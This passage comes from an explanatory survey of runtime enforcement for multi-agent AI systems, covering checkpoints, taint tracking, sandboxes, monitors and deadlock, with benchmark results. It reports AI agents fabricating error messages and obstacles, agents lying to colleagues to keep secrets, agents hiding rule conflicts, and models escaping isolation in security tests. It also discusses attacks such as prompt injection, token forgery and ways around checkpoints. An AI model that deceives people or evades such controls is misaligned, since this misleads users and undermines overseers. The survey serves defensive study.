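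Looking at meaning as well as sources can reduce false alarms. In *Ghost in the Agent*, Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026) compared two trackers on 400 scenarios. Outside content influenced the agent's action in half of them. FIDES, which relies mainly on the path from source to action, missed 92 of these 200 and wrongly flagged 106 of the other 200. The researchers' own tracker, NeuroTaint, also compares the meaning of the texts and tests whether the action would change without the source. It missed 13, mostly after repeated paraphrasing, and wrongly flagged 16. However, NeuroTaint examines logs after the agent has acted, so it could not have stopped the Titan email.

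*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests replacing all-or-nothing labels with graded ones that estimate how much a text reveals about its source. The email about opening hours would then have a Titan label close to zero. An enforcer would need a threshold below which text counts as harmless, and even a very short text can reveal a secret name.

### Results on 200 scenarios

The designers tested Distributed Sentinel on PhantomEcosystem, a benchmark they built. It has 17 agents in seven areas of a fictional company, with 160 violations in nine categories and 40 legitimate flows of information. The legitimate flows resemble violations, but their audience or purpose is permitted.

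They compared it with two simpler enforcers. In one, the model GPT-5.4 judged each action without information from other departments. The other searched for keywords. The main measure was the *F1 score*, which combines two quantities:

- **Precision (P):** the share of blocked flows that were violations.
- **Recall (R):** the share of violations that the enforcer blocked.

F1 = 2PR ÷ (P + R)

Distributed Sentinel scored 0.95, GPT-5.4 scored 0.85 and the keyword search scored 0.65. The largest difference was in "side-channel" violations, where agents combine harmless-looking facts to infer a secret. Distributed Sentinel caught 95% of these and the other two enforcers caught none.

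The designers then removed one component at a time:

| Component removed | F1 score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.95 |
| Simulation of the action | 0.86 |
| Use of the conversation's history to identify what a message refers to | 0.83 |
| Language model that matches text to records | 0.79 |
| Queries to other departments | 0.62 |
| Tokens | 0.53 |

Communication between the sidecars therefore contributed most. Without tokens, the marketing sidecar has no information about where the bug report came from, and without queries, it can't check R&D's records.

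Each check took about 106 milliseconds on a powerful graphics processor: 90 to match the text to records and 16 to run the simulation and the queries. A language-model agent typically takes half a second to two seconds to write a response, so the check adds 5% to 21% to that time.

The most informative comparison would be with a central enforcer that can see every department's records, because it would show what the company loses by keeping them separate. The paper lists a central version with partial records among its comparisons but reports no result for it. The paper's rule checker, which had full access to the benchmark's data labels and authorisation rules, agreed with the correct answers in 98.5% of scenarios, compared with 92% for Distributed Sentinel. Keeping the records separate may not explain this gap, because the rule checker worked from structured data and did not have to interpret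 free text.

### How many legitimate flows it blocked

Distributed Sentinel blocked 11 of the 40 legitimate flows, or 27.5%. Its designers did not highlight this number, but it follows from their figures. A recall of 0.96 on 160 violations means that the system caught about 154. With a precision of 0.93, those violations were 93% of everything it blocked, so it blocked about 154 ÷ 0.93 ≈ 166 flows. Eleven or twelve of these must have been legitimate, and only eleven fits the published accuracy of 0.92.

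| Enforcer | Violations blocked (of 160) | Legitimate flows blocked (of 40) | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distributed Sentinel | 154 | 11 | 0.95 |
| GPT-5.4 judging each action | 118 | 0 | 0.85 |
| Keyword search | 77 | 0 | 0.65 |
| Blocking everything | 160 | 40 | 0.89 |

The last row, which is not from the designers' tests, shows that the F1 score gives little weight to needless restriction when most flows are violations. Four fifths of the benchmark's flows are violations, so an enforcer that blocked every message would score 0.89, more than GPT-5.4 did.

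Violations are presumably much rarer in a real office. If 100 flows in 10,000 were violations and the error rates stayed the same, Distributed Sentinel would block 96 of them along with about 2,700 legitimate flows, so fewer than one block in 25 would be correct.

The designers also ran a user study with 24 security engineers, software developers and compliance officers, who estimated that the system would block under 2% of legitimate operations. They had reviewed 50 of its decisions: 30 correct blocks, 10 correct approvals and 10 ambiguous cases. The sample had no group of clearly mistaken blocks, so the participants had little basis for estimating how common these would be.

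The two figures may differ partly because they describe different kinds of message. The benchmark's legitimate flows are deliberately hard to distinguish from violations, while most office mail is easier. The benchmark also has only 40 such flows, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 16% to 43%. Even the lower end is eight times the participants' estimate. A company would have to measure the rate on its own mail before relying on either figure.

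### How often models broke the rules without an enforcer

The designers also ran eight models on the benchmark without any enforcer, giving each agent only the policies of its own department. They then applied Distributed Sentinel to the same decisions:

| Model | Violations without enforcement | Violations with enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13.8% | 5.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.2% | 5.0% |
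| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21.9% | 3.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 40.6% | 3.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 43.1% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.8% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 88.1% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 97.5% | 5.0% |

Enforcement brought all eight models to a similar level. It made the most difference for agents that carried out almost every request and the least for Claude Opus 4.6, which refused most risky requests on its own. The designers attribute the remaining violations to failures in matching text to records.

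How often a model breaks the rules without enforcement depends heavily on the test. Claude Opus 4.6 broke them in 14% of risky cases here, but in 93% of risky cases in Wu and Gong's single-agent benchmark. There the agent had no policies in its prompt, and its instructions were to work fast and avoid unnecessary questions. Neither percentage is a general measure of how often the model would leak a secret such as Titan.

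The designers' breakdown by category also doesn't match the overall rates. Claude Opus 4.6 had no violations in six of the nine categories and violation rates of at most 15% in the other three. These rates can't average to its overall 13.8% unless most of the violations in the benchmark belong to a single category. The general finding that models often break rules they cannot see is more reliable than the ranking of models or categories.

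An independent benchmark, *CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026), supports that finding. It gave nine models office tasks in which they had to pass on some of the information they found and withhold the rest. The models disclosed something sensitive in 15.8% to 50.9% of cases, and those that passed on more of the necessary information also tended to leak more. DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest violation rate but passed on only 53% of what the recipient needed, while Grok-3 had the highest violation rate and passed on 95%. An agent's own caution can therefore restrict useful work too.

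### Harm that appears only in combined records

The designers prove that if Distributed Sentinel allows an action, the action breaks no company rule. The proof requires that departments have written down all their rules and that every token reaches the sidecars that need it. It has three steps:

1. Some rule in a single department's graph shows that the action is a violation.
2. A token from that department reaches the acting agent's sidecar.
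3. The sidecar queries the department, receives "False" and blocks the action.

The first step holds for Titan, because R&D's records alone show that the name must stay secret. It fails when the harm appears only after someone combines records from several departments.

*The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal, 2025) gives an example with three agents. The first has a record of which customer numbers bought which medical products, the second has the names behind the numbers, and the third has insurance claims. A person who questions all three can learn that John bought a blood pressure monitor and a cholesterol test but has no diagnosed heart condition, and infer that he is privately checking for one. If each department permits its own part to be released, every query returns "True" and Distributed Sentinel's guarantee does not apply. Spera's payroll counterexample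 has the same structure.

If one email contained all three parts, the acting agent's sidecar would hold all three tokens and could detect the combination, provided someone had already written a rule against it. The designers' sample code has such rules, including one that stops an agent from sending salary data together with personal data outside the company. It also has a separate check for side-channel violations. The high scores on combined information therefore probably depend on these extra rules and are weak evidence about the yes-or-no queries.

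A list of combinations doesn't help if the person asks three separate questions and combines the answers outside the company, because no single action contains all the parts. The enforcers would then have to share what each has already disclosed. Patil and colleagues tested a defence of this kind, in which agents share their histories of questions and answers but not their data. The agents vote on each new request and refuse it if any one of them votes against it.

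They used 119 scenarios, some with a sensitive conclusion and some with a harmless one. Three defences gave these ranges across three models:

| Defence | Sensitive requests blocked | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent reasons step by step about the request | As low as 31–39% for two of the models | 64–76% |
| Each agent also considers what the questioner may be trying to learn | 89–97% | 53–62% |
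| Agents share histories and vote | 86–90% | 66–70% |

Sharing histories allowed more useful work than individual suspicion did, with almost the same protection. It also reveals each department's past conversations to the others, which Distributed Sentinel is designed to avoid.

### What the yes-or-no answers reveal

The paper also proves that each answer reveals at most one *bit*, the information in a single yes or no. The answer tells the marketing sidecar that it can't send the email but doesn't give the reason, so R&D's other records stay private.

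However, this limit applies only to the answer. In the Titan example, the token that marketing's sidecar receives already contains the project name, an NDA label and a ban on external audiences. The marketing agent doesn't see these details, but its sidecar does, so the sidecar could often decide without querying R&D. A query is still useful when the rule may have changed, for example because Titan has since gone on sale.

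Repeated queries can also leak information, with k one-bit answers revealing up to k bits. Someone in marketing who took control of the sidecar and obtained the identifiers of R&D's 1,000 projects could list every secret one with 1,000 queries. The designers acknowledge that repeated queries could expose the structure of a department's records. They suggest limiting the number of queries or adding random noise to the answers, but they have not tested either. Noise would make some answers wrong, so the sidecars would either block more legitimate messages or let more violations through.

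An optional version uses *zero-knowledge proofs*, a cryptographic method that lets R&D prove its answer is correct without revealing the records behind it. Each proof takes about 45 milliseconds to generate. The answers themselves are still revealed, so they still accumulate.

### Compromised agents and stolen keys

Distributed Sentinel assumes that agents are well-intentioned and lack only information. The designers do not claim that it protects against prompt injection or hijacked agents, though they suggest adding other defences to the sidecars. They name several ways in which the system could fail:

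- An agent could communicate through a channel that its sidecar does not monitor.
- Several compromised agents could pass data among themselves to disguise its origin.
- A violation could follow a pattern that no written rule covers.
- An attacker who stole a department's signing key could forge tokens.

The sample code also has a weakness in its signatures. The designers' proof that outsiders can't forge tokens assumes that a department signs with a private key and others check the signature with a public one, but the code uses the same secret key for both. Any sidecar that could check R&D's tokens could therefore also forge them, for example by issuing one that permits external audiences for Titan.

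The designers have tested the system only on their own 200 scenarios and have not yet studied it in a working company.

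## One checkpoint for a whole fleet: OpenAgentFlow, FORGE and Anthropic's 1,000-agent team

A shared checkpoint is a single enforcer that inspects every action by a fleet's agents before it takes effect. In Distributed Sentinel, each department keeps its own records, so the sidecars have to query one another. A shared checkpoint avoids these queries by holding the rules and the history of all the agents in one place.

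Researchers in Shenzhen and Hong Kong designed OpenAgentFlow, which appeared in September 2026, for fleets of agents from different makers. Some agents call other software directly, while others tap buttons on a screen as a person would. *OpenAgentFlow* begins with an office example in which an accounting agent reads payroll data, a finance agent uses the data in a budget report, and a sales agent emails the report to a customer. Each step is routine for the agent that takes it, and the sales agent may not know that the report contains salaries.

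### One email through four stages

OpenAgentFlow intercepts an action after an agent has decided on it but before the mail server, app or database receives it. If the action is an email, the message and address are settled by then, but nothing has left the company.

Actions arrive in many formats, so a small program first describes each one in a common format. The description lists the session, the agent, the channel, the type of action, its target, its content, its provenance, other relevant context and the time. One rule can then cover both an agent that types a phone number into a calendar app and one that sends the number through the app's programming interface. An email, for example, stays in its original format, and the mail server receives it as usual if the checkpoint allows it.

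The checkpoint examines the description in up to four stages. Suppose the company has a rule against sending payroll data to outsiders:

| Stage | What it checks | The sales agent's email |
|---|---|---|
| T1 | Explicit rules about each agent's tools and targets, and about high-impact actions such as payments and deletions | Passes, because the sales agent may write to customers |
| T2 | Sensitive patterns, and values that the checkpoint observed earlier in the session | Fails, because the report contains a salary that came from the payroll system |
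| T3 | The meaning of the action, as judged by a small language model | Not reached |
| T4 | Actions that T3 could not settle or that a rule marked for review, as judged by a larger model | Not reached |

The checkpoint can also escalate an action for further review or rewrite it, for example by removing the salaries from the report. It always writes an audit record with a summary of the action, the decision, the rule or stage responsible and the supporting evidence. For this email, an auditor could trace the salary back to the accounting agent's query, which the sales agent never saw.

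### Why the rules and the history stay outside the agents

No single agent in the payroll example has the whole history. An agent's own account of where a value came from may be wrong, especially if an attacker has influenced the agent. The rule-based stages of OpenAgentFlow therefore ignore such accounts and rely on what the checkpoint itself observed on screens and in tool call results.

Rules are also easier to change when they are kept outside the agents. The idea comes from OpenFlow, a networking standard that separates the rules for handling traffic from the switches that carry it. Similarly, an administrator can add a rule to OpenAgentFlow without changing any agent. *OpenAgentFlow* tested this with 30 cases, and the system decided 27 correctly. The three errors came from how it compares values; for instance, a short number could match part of a stored phone number.

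A comparison with AgentSpec, a rule checker from another research group, shows how much the history of actions matters. OpenAgentFlow's designers ran AgentSpec twice with the same rules on their main test, which includes 172 harmful actions. AgentSpec blocked none of them when it could examine only the current action, but 94.2% when it also had a log of earlier actions. OpenAgentFlow blocked 95.3%. On a second test, however, AgentSpec with the log wrongly blocked 11 of 47 safe actions, while OpenAgentFlow wrongly blocked three.

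More history did not help every enforcer. Llama Guard, a language model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, blocked 77.9% of the harmful actions when it read only the current action and 53.5% when it also read the earlier steps. The designers attribute the drop to the classifier having to infer from plain text which value came from which source.

### Following values from one agent to the next

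In one of the designers' test sequences, an agent looks up a contact named Zhang, which the rules allow, and the checkpoint stores the phone number and email address. It then blocks a calendar entry that contains the number. After a rewrite changes the entry to "Prepare agenda", the checkpoint allows it. When an agent later puts the same number in the label of an alarm, the checkpoint blocks that too, because the number is still in its memory.

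Entries without the number or the address pass freely, even in the same session. This avoids the label creep that can affect Distributed Sentinel. However, tracking values can miss data that has changed form. If the finance agent adds up forty salaries and reports only the total, T2 would find no match because the report contains none of the original figures. The company would then have to rely on the language models in T3 and T4.

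### Results from cases, recorded runs and live phones

*OpenAgentFlow* reports these results:

| Test | Correct decisions | Harmful actions stopped | Safe actions wrongly stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 cases written by the designers | 94.00% | 95.35% | 7.81% |
| 200 further cases with a wider range of threats | 95.50% | 96.08% | 6.38% |
| 1,220 cases from a public benchmark | 97.62% | 96.59% | 1.96% |
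| 98 runs on a simulated Android phone | 90.82%, or 92.86% after adjustment | 82.50% | 3.45% |

The 94.00% score depends heavily on how many difficult cases the designers included. They wrote ten disguised leaks and ten harmless values that look sensitive, such as order numbers and room codes. OpenAgentFlow caught two of the disguised leaks and blocked all ten harmless values, but it decided the other 280 cases correctly.

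The public benchmark, AgentDojo-Traj, consists of recorded agent runs that each stop just before a tool call. It is better evidence because other researchers wrote and labelled the cases. The designers used Qwen3.8-27B as the larger model in T4, and they also tested that model alone by having it judge every action:

- Alone, the model stopped 347 of the 352 unsafe actions but also 99 of the 868 safe ones.
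- In OpenAgentFlow, it judged only the 502 actions that the earlier stages had passed on. The whole system stopped 340 unsafe actions and 17 safe ones.

With the stages, the system therefore avoided most of the needless restriction but missed seven more violations. The result also depends on the model. With Gemini 3 Flash in T4, the system wrongly stopped 8.18% of safe actions. Every case ran in a separate session and mainly tested the stages that judge meaning, so the highest of the four scores is weak evidence of how well the checkpoint tracks data between agents.

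The Android test used live agents, which did not always follow the test script. In one task labelled harmless, the agent copied a contact's phone number and email address into a finance app, and the checkpoint blocked it. Under the original label, this counted as an error. The adjusted score of 92.86% is based instead on what the agent tried to do, although the designers had reviewed the behaviour in only half of the runs. The percentages exclude two further runs that left no usable record. The rate for harmful actions, based on the original labels, is 33 of 40, the weakest result of the four tests.

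### Rules that follow dependencies

In *Policy Compiler for Secure Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) present FORGE, a checkpoint that records every message, tool call and tool result in a graph, with an arrow from each event to any later event that may depend on it. They first released it in February 2026 as PCAS. Administrators write the policy as if-then rules in Datalog.

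A Datalog rule can use its own conclusions. For example, this rule carries a label for untrusted content from event x to event y:

Tainted(y) if DependsOn(y, x) and Tainted(x)

If a web page influences one agent's message and the message influences a second agent's report, FORGE applies the rule twice and labels the report as tainted. The chain can be of any length and pass through any number of agents. A similar rule spreads a label for secret data, and a third rule combines the two:

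Deny(a) if ExternalSend(a) and Tainted(a) and HasSecret(a)

FORGE can enforce a global rule blocking any outgoing message that depends on both untrusted content and secret data. Willison calls the combination of untrusted content, secret data and outside communication the "lethal trifecta". FORGE can enforce the rule even when these three are split among different agents.

The graph also catches the total of forty salaries, because the total depends on the payroll data even though it contains none of the original figures. A language model's answer may depend on anything in its conversation, so FORGE draws an arrow to the answer from every earlier message the model received. A harmless greeting written after the payroll query would therefore get the same label as the budget report and be restricted needlessly, but missing arrows would leave gaps in enforcement.

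A graph is more precise than a log when several agents work at once. A log might show that a supervisor approved a request at 10:00 and that an agent opened a medical file at 10:01. A graph would also show whether the approval was for that agent.

When one rule allows an action and another forbids it, FORGE blocks the action and sends the agent an explanation, often with a suggestion, so it can try something else. Palumbo and colleagues guarantee that no forbidden action takes effect as long as FORGE intercepts every relevant action and its graph correctly records the relevant events, dependencies and identities. The guarantee covers only the Datalog rules, which may not match what the company meant. A language model can translate a written policy into Datalog, but it may omit a condition or invent one, so Palumbo and colleagues advise checking the translation in both directions before use.

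### How FORGE performed

The most relevant test involved five agents that assess whether a type of drug is associated with a health problem. They were supposed to get a supervisor's approval before reading drug labels held by the US Food and Drug Administration. In 15 trials without FORGE, the agents read labels without approval 40 times. With FORGE, they never did, because it blocked 40 attempts, after which the agents requested approval and tried again. The final answers were correct in all 15 trials both with and without FORGE. The average time rose from 59.4 to 67.3 seconds with FORGE.

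Palumbo and colleagues also divided a personal assistant named OpenClaw into four agents, which serve its owner Alex, Alex's manager, a project team and a client. When the manager's agent asked whether Alex was free that week, the personal agent's first reply mentioned doctor's appointments and a dinner with Alex's parents. FORGE blocked the reply and prompted the model to give times without reasons. The model rewrote the reply without access to the original records, so it could remove private details but not add new ones. The manager received only the times when Alex was free or busy. The rule against giving reasons uses a language model to recognise them in the text, and a cleverly worded reply might get past it.

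The largest test of attacks used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents read web pages, emails and other content with hidden instructions. GPT-4o carried out 97 harmless tasks and 949 attacked runs in each of five rounds. In all the configurations below, the software also repeated the user's request after every batch of tool results, which makes the agent less likely to follow an attacker:

| Additional defence | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless tasks completed |
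|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1% | 83.7% |
| Only tools that a language model selected from the user's request | 3.1% | 73.4% |
| FORGE with a label-based policy | 0.6% | 33.2% |
| FORGE with a provenance policy | 0.9% | 62.5% |

The label-based policy blocks every consequential action once the agent has read untrusted content. The provenance policy allows or blocks an action based on the action itself, including whether the user asked for it and where its target came from. With the provenance policy, the same enforcer completed almost twice as many tasks, so the choice of rules strongly affects how much work a checkpoint blocks. Even with this policy, the agent's completion rate on harmless tasks was 21 percentage points lower than with no additional defence.

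FORGE caused no such loss on τ²-bench, a test of customer service. The average success rate across three language models rose from 74.7% to 81.5% on airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on retail tasks, although Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly worse on both. Following the company's rules is part of the task, and an agent that is told why it broke a rule can correct its mistake and still succeed. Each conversation involved a single agent, so these results test the rules more than the tracking between agents.

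### A thousand agents behind one gateway

*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a much larger fleet of one lead agent and 999 helpers. In a run that Anthropic published in November, they wrote a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. The agents ran on an early version of Claude Fable 5.2 and finished in 28.7 hours.

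Anthropic had already produced such a proof in September, with dozens of agents and a researcher who directed them for 11 days. The new team had no researcher directing it and no special software for organising the work, but it started with 60 statements to prove, a one-sentence sketch of the route, the necessary definitions and 47 smaller results from the September proof. It used a third as many output tokens (the pieces of text that a model generates), and its proof was a seventh as long.

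Anthropic combined several controls:

- **Sandboxes:** Each agent ran on its own small virtual machine, without internet access.
- **Gateway:** Each sandbox had a single connection to the outside, which led to a gateway. The gateway passed requests to the Claude model, a shared store of files and a shared database where agents claimed tasks and left notes.
- **Classifier:** An automatic classifier checked every shell command and file edit before it ran.
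- **Offline monitor:** A separate monitor reviewed each of the team's actions without holding them up.

The sandbox and gateway limit what an agent can reach, while the classifier checks what the agent tries to do within those limits. The monitor can detect actions the classifier missed, but only after they have happened.

Separate sandboxes were also needed for practical reasons. When Anthropic ran teams of 100 agents on one shared machine, more than half of the runs used up the available memory, disk space or processing power, and staff had to stop or restart them.

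Martin calls the run a toy experiment and concludes that such teams can achieve ambitious goals within carefully designed safety boundaries. One successful run shows that this is possible but doesn't measure reliability, because one success in one attempt is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 2.5% to 100% at the 95% confidence level. The finished proof also doesn't show how many harmful commands the classifier would miss. Measuring that would require a test with a known number of harmful commands.

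The task was also unusually easy to contain. The agents needed nothing from the internet, and Lean could check their work automatically. A sales agent, by contrast, has to write to people outside the company, and no program can prove that its email is harmless.

### Actions that go around the checkpoint

A checkpoint cannot stop an action that doesn't pass through it. OpenAgentFlow covers only the tools and screens that engineers have connected to it. FORGE intercepts calls through supported agent software and common web libraries, but a program that opens its own network connection can bypass it. Unusual timing can also leave a gap. If one operation starts several others at the same moment, FORGE may decide before all their messages have entered its graph.

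A sandbox with a single exit closes many of these routes, but the sandbox itself can fail. OpenAI reported that in July 2026, during internal security tests, its models got around controls meant to isolate them and broke into OpenAI's research infrastructure and systems of the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI concluded that security controls must be independent of one another.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, published in May 2026, describes data getting out through an approved exit. A proxy that Anthropic had written to filter outgoing traffic failed to stop the data, while the established isolation software around it worked properly. A company's own checkpoint is usually new, so it has not had the many years of testing against skilled attackers that common isolation software has had.

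Classifiers miss some harmful actions too. The classifier in Anthropic's coding product catches about 83% of "overeager" actions, in which the agent does more than the user wanted. At that rate, if each of 1,000 agents attempted one such action, about 170 would get through, though the classifier in the Fermat run may have performed differently. Asking people to approve each action is not a reliable substitute, because Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of permission requests and paid less attention as requests increased.

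### When every agent depends on one component

If a shared checkpoint fails, the whole fleet must either stop or continue without protection, whereas the failure of one robot's own safety filter leaves the other robots protected. Anthropic had a related problem when it ran an office product, Claude Cowork, entirely inside a virtual machine, because any failure while the machine was starting made the product unusable. Anthropic then moved the agent's main program outside the machine and kept only the code that the agent runs inside, so the agent could still respond and help find the fault if the machine failed.

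Running several copies of the checkpoint can reduce this risk. FORGE can spread decisions over a group of evaluators that each hold a copy of the graph. Before an evaluator decides, it waits until its copy includes everything the action may depend on. But extra copies don't protect against a mistaken rule, because they all apply it. Since administrators can update a whole fleet quickly, one error can block useful work or permit a leak across all the agents at once.

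A checkpoint also concentrates sensitive information. OpenAgentFlow's memory holds the phone numbers, addresses and other protected values it has observed during a session, whichever agent retrieved them. An intruder who gained access could learn more than they would from any single agent. Distributed Sentinel avoids this by keeping separate records.

### Delay

Checking written rules takes very little time. In OpenAgentFlow, T2 took less than half a millisecond to decide 99% of the actions it handled. With 32 agents working at once, the median decision in FORGE took 0.72 milliseconds, including the time to send the request and receive the answer. When Palumbo and colleagues replayed recorded requests, FORGE made about 24,000 decisions per second.

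Language models are much slower. In *OpenAgentFlow*'s comparison, a checker that used GPT-4o to interpret every action took an average of 1.2 seconds per action. OpenAgentFlow limits this delay by sending only some actions to its larger model, but on the public benchmark it still sent 41% of them.

Blocked actions cause further delay, because the agent has to read the explanation and try again. In FORGE's small document-theft test, the average time per scenario rose from 5.3 seconds without enforcement to between 7.6 and 11.1 seconds, depending on the policy. The agent without enforcement sent the secret file to the attacker in all five trials, and the agents with FORGE never did.

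An offline monitor avoids the delay by examining actions afterwards, but Anthropic prefers to inspect the results of tool calls before an agent reads them. If a hidden instruction in a result has already led an agent to send data out, the log may contain only an ordinary, authorised request.

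## Language-model agents whose rules or claims block one another

Language-model agents, like robots, can deadlock when they compete for files, database records and tasks, because each may be waiting for something that another holds. *DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) used the dining philosophers problem to measure how often this happens.

Five philosophers sit at a round table with one fork between each pair of neighbours. A philosopher needs both adjacent forks to eat and puts them down afterwards. If all five pick up the fork on their left at the same moment, each must wait for the neighbour on the right to put one down. This *circular wait* continues until someone gives up a fork.

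### How often five agents got stuck

In DPBench, five copies of one language model play the dining philosophers. At each step, an agent sees only the two forks beside it and can grab the left one, grab the right one, release what it holds or wait. Hasan and BusiReddyGari counted a run as a deadlock if the agents ever held all five forks and none had two, or if they had not eaten enough meals after 30 steps. This measure is strict because an agent could still put its fork down on the next step.

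| Model | Deadlocks when all act at once | Deadlocks when they act in turn |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 25.0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55.0% | 60.0% |
| Grok 4.1 | 70.0% | 25.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 76.7% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90.0% | 0% |
| Random choice of action | 13.3% | 0% |

No model did better than agents that chose their actions at random. Copies of one model with the same instructions tend to make the same choice, whereas random agents rarely all reach for the same side. Each rate comes from only 20 or 30 runs, so GPT-5.2's result is statistically indistinguishable from chance.

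When its agents acted in turn, Claude Opus 4.5 failed by running out of steps without ever forming a circular wait. In these failed runs, the agents chose to wait about 36% of the time.

### Messages, instructions and group size

Hasan and BusiReddyGari then varied the conditions for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model that had deadlocked most often:

| Change | Deadlocks | Meals per step (whole group) |
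|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 0.15 |
| One round of messages before each action | 86.7% | 0.14 |
| Three rounds of messages | 0% | 0.56 |
| Five rounds of messages | 5.0% | 0.53 |
| Instruction to predict what the neighbours will do | 5.0% | 0.59 |
| Instruction to wait a turn or two now and then | 0% | 0.28 |
| Instruction that odd and even seats start on different sides | 0% | 0.73 |
| Ten philosophers instead of five | 10.0% | 1.11 |

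In a single round, all the agents announce their plans at once, so they discover a clash only when it is time to act. Further rounds let them revise their plans. Even with three rounds, an agent's action matched its announced plan only 76% of the time, but that was enough to prevent deadlock. Three rounds required four to five times as many calls to the model, while an extra paragraph of instructions added almost no overhead. Giving the agents a record of the last few steps made no clear difference.

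The effect of group size comes partly from the puzzle itself. A full circular wait among ten philosophers requires all ten to hold exactly one fork each, which is less likely than all five doing so in a group of five. A large office team in which everyone needs the same file would not get this benefit from its size.

Hasan and BusiReddyGari conclude that the protocol around the agents, not the model's capability, determines whether they deadlock. Their evidence about the protocol is good, at least for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their claim about capability goes too far, because they tested most of the changes on that model alone, and five models under identical conditions had deadlock rates from 25% to 90%.

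### A fixed order, or different rules for different agents

One classical remedy is to have all agents claim resources in a fixed order. If the forks are numbered 1 to 5 and every philosopher must pick up the lower-numbered fork first, the philosopher between forks 5 and 1 has to start with fork 1. Nobody then starts with fork 5, so it stays free for someone who already holds another fork. More generally, an agent that holds one resource can wait only for a higher-numbered one. The numbers therefore rise along any chain of waiting agents, so the chain can never return to its start.

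The same rule works in an office. If every agent must claim the customer database before the invoice folder, two agents can't each hold one and wait for the other.

The other remedy is to break the symmetry between the agents, so that they don't all make the same move. One philosopher can pick up the right fork first while the others start with the left, or each can wait for a random time before acting. Having one philosopher start on the opposite side rules out a circular wait, while random waiting only makes it unlikely. At a round table, numbering the forks can also break the symmetry, because it makes one philosopher start on the opposite side.

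A rule in a prompt works only if the model follows it, but software can provide a firmer guarantee. *SyncPlan* (2026) describes a system that records which agent is waiting for which and searches this record for loops. When it finds one, a coordinating program makes a new plan. *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* (Bollig, Függer and Nowak, 2026) describes a way to prevent the loops from forming. An engineer writes one description of who sends messages to whom, and software derives a program for each agent from it. The agents can't deadlock over these messages, whatever the models write in them.

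### Rules that no answer can satisfy

Some sets of rules have no solution in any order, unlike the dining philosophers problem, in which everyone can eat by taking turns. *Is Your Agent Playing Dead?* (Rodríguez, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) studies what an agent does under such rules. The work began after a test of a banking agent that ran on GPT-4o. When a user threatened that its connection would "die", the agent produced three fake error messages with memory addresses, then resumed normal service once the user relented.

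In the controlled experiments, the agent had to help customers with their bills, but software blocked its access to the billing records. A second model played an increasingly frustrated customer. The researchers added instructions level by level to rule out honest answers. One level removed all billing data and forbade the agent from dropping its role, the next forbade it from citing bank policy, and a later one forbade it from retracting earlier statements.

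At the five lowest levels, the researchers found no fabrication in 420 turns. The agent instead revealed data from its prompt, dropped its role or referred the customer elsewhere. The researchers also ran four 60-turn sessions at each of two higher levels, and the agent fabricated obstacles in six of the eight sessions. It fabricated them in 14 of 240 turns at the lower level and 71 of 240 at the higher one. In one case it blamed a slow "hand-off" between two computer systems, although its prompt described no such process.

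Correct information did not reliably stop the fabrication. The agent used the real balance when the researchers supplied it before any fabrication. When they supplied it after three or more fabricated answers, the agent ignored it and continued its fabricated account. Each result comes from a single trial.

The study is also limited because it tested only GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and used conversations longer than most customers would tolerate. The lower levels had added permission to give "plausible explanations" and hints that encouraged evasive answers, so the later fabrication was less spontaneous than the paper suggests.

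The conflict also lay entirely within one agent's own constraints, so any bearing on conflicts between separate enforcers is an inference. If two enforcers block an agent with incompatible demands, it might respond the same way, especially if it has to explain the delay but may not reveal the real reason. Letting the agent report that its rules conflict would remove that pressure. Rodríguez and colleagues also suggest that software check whether all the active rules can be satisfied before the agent replies, and pass the case to a person if they cannot. They have not tested this.

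### When agents represent people with incompatible wishes

Newer models also mislead when several agents' demands conflict. In *Trilemma*, Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi (2026) simulated a company in which four employees let their agents divide up two tasks. Private messages show that Alice and Carol both avoid working with Bob because of past harassment, but one of them has to join him. Their agents must keep private matters secret, while the agent that chairs the discussion keeps asking for reasons.

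Only 16 of 70 runs with open-weight models ended with both tasks staffed. Usually both agents claimed the task that didn't include Bob, and neither gave way. Some agents proposed a coin flip, but the other agent usually refused. In one of the two runs where a flip took place, the losing agent kept its claim, so a tie-breaking rule also needs an enforcer.

Of the 135 agents that tried to avoid Bob, 41 made false claims and another 66 gave a true but misleading reason. Stronger secrecy instructions cut the share of agents that revealed the preference from 71% to 1%, but more agents then misled their colleagues. Also telling agents never to lie did not reduce false claims. Two closed models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, made false claims less often, in 4 and 2 of 20 cases respectively. Taraz and colleagues tested only one scenario, designed to give agents no easy option, so these rates don't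 show how often agents deceive people in ordinary work.

An agent may also resolve a conflict without mentioning it. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) describes 1,383 runs in which a user's stored preference contradicted the instructions for a task. The agents named the conflict in 5.1% of runs and stopped to ask in 5.9%. In the other 89.0% they did not disclose the conflict, often because they responded with only a tool call and no text. A company that wants to know about such conflicts needs software that detects them.

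### Deciding which rule prevails

Suppose a customer asks a shop to delete her personal data. A privacy rule requires the shop's records agent to delete it within 30 days, but an accounting rule requires the shop to keep invoices for seven years, and her name is on three recent ones. If a different enforcer upholds each rule, the agent can't satisfy both.

Joshi, Finin and colleagues (2026), in *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems*, present AgenticRei, a prototype enforcer that separates four kinds of rule. "Deontic" refers to the logic of what one may and must do. The shop's rules would fit into its categories like this:

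| Kind of rule | Meaning | In the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | The agent may act | It may delete customer records |
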